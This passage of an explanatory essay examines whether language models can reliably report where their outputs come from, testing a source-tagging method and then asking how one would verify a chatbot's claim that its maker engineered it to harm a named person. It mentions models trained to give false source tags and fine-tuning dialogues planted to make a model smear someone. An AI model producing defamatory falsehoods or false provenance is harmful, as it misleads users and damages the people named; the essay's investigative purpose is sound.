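In another test, each question combined facts from two sources. The researchers sampled ten responses per question and counted a success if both correct tags appeared at least once, regardless of any wrong tags. DebugLM succeeded more than 99% of the time, but only 21% to 30% of its answers were right. It seems to have been able to link a question to its sources even when it couldn't reproduce what they contained.

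A more convincing test would randomly divide similar material between two tags, much as Krasheninnikov and colleagues divided people between stages. A test that gave each of 199 invented authors a separate tag comes closer to this. DebugLM beat the other methods on that test, but a tag used for only one author is almost another name for that author.

Even reliable tags would help only with models trained to produce them. Mo and colleagues say it is still unclear whether tagging can scale to millions of overlapping sources, and they warn that someone could deliberately train a model to give false tags. Tagging may also reduce general ability. The tagged Llama model scored 52% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 59% for the original, though some of that drop could come from the other fine-tuning.

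DebugLM learns to attach a source tag to its answers, but none of its five tags means "made up", which is a further problem for false statements like the Holmen story. A version trained on news might tag the story as Norwegian crime reporting. That tag would reasonably describe what the story resembles, but it would not show that any article accused Holmen.

### A chatbot that says it was built to harm someone

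Suppose a chatbot generates the claim that its maker engineered it to harm a named person, much as Gemini did about Starbuck. The claim may not meet the reference condition, because it can be unclear what "I" refers to. A company may run several models, update them often and give them different hidden instructions, so a claim about "I" in one model's output is not evidence about another model or an earlier version. The "I" may also refer to a character the user set up in the prompt.

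One could test a chatbot's confession to a plot against someone by asking the question neutrally, asking it again after stating that the company took special care to be fair to this person, and then asking about people who don't exist. If the chatbot also describes a plot against invented people, its confession is not a report about its training.

Some parts of the statement may meet the causation condition while others don't. A tendency to produce falsehoods about a person could influence the model's description of itself, as trained tendencies did in the studies above. Researchers with access to the weights could test this by training the tendency into some copies of the model and not others, then counting how often each copy produces the confession in reply to the same neutral question.

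The word "engineered" is different because it makes a claim about intent. If one company trained a model to smear someone and another ended up with exactly the same weights through careless data selection, both models would produce the same confession with the same probability, given the same input. So unless the training data or the input described the plan, the claim about intent fails the causation condition, even if it is true.

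Different records would be needed to confirm each part:

| Part of the statement | What could confirm it |
| --- | --- |
| The model produces falsehoods about this person | Logs of its answers, and repeated tests of the same version |
| Training caused this | Checkpoints from before and after each stage, with the data used in between |
| The company intended it | Records of who chose the data and instructions, and why |

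The full conversation and the hidden instructions are the easiest records to check. If either contains the accusation, the model may simply have repeated it. The next records to check are the example dialogues, the preference data and any guidelines for the people or models that judged the answers. These are worth checking because they are small (OLMo's dialogues amount to about one six-thousandth of its main corpus) and because, as Šekrst points out, somebody decided to include them. Fifty dialogues that disparage one activist would be much more suspicious there than fifty hostile web pages in a corpus of billions.

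If such dialogues turned up, the developer could compare how often the checkpoints before and after that stage produce the falsehoods. A large increase would suggest that the stage contributed to them. Retraining from the earlier checkpoint several times, with and without the dialogues, would show whether the dialogues caused the falsehoods. Neither test is possible if the developer kept only the finished model.

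Finding nothing would count against deliberate targeting but not quite rule it out, because training can disadvantage a group of people without naming any of them. Hostile dialogues in the dataset would not prove intent either, because staff might have generated them with an older model that already produced the falsehoods, without anyone reading them. The dataset's version history would show who added the dialogues and when, and internal messages might show whether that person knew what the dialogues contained.
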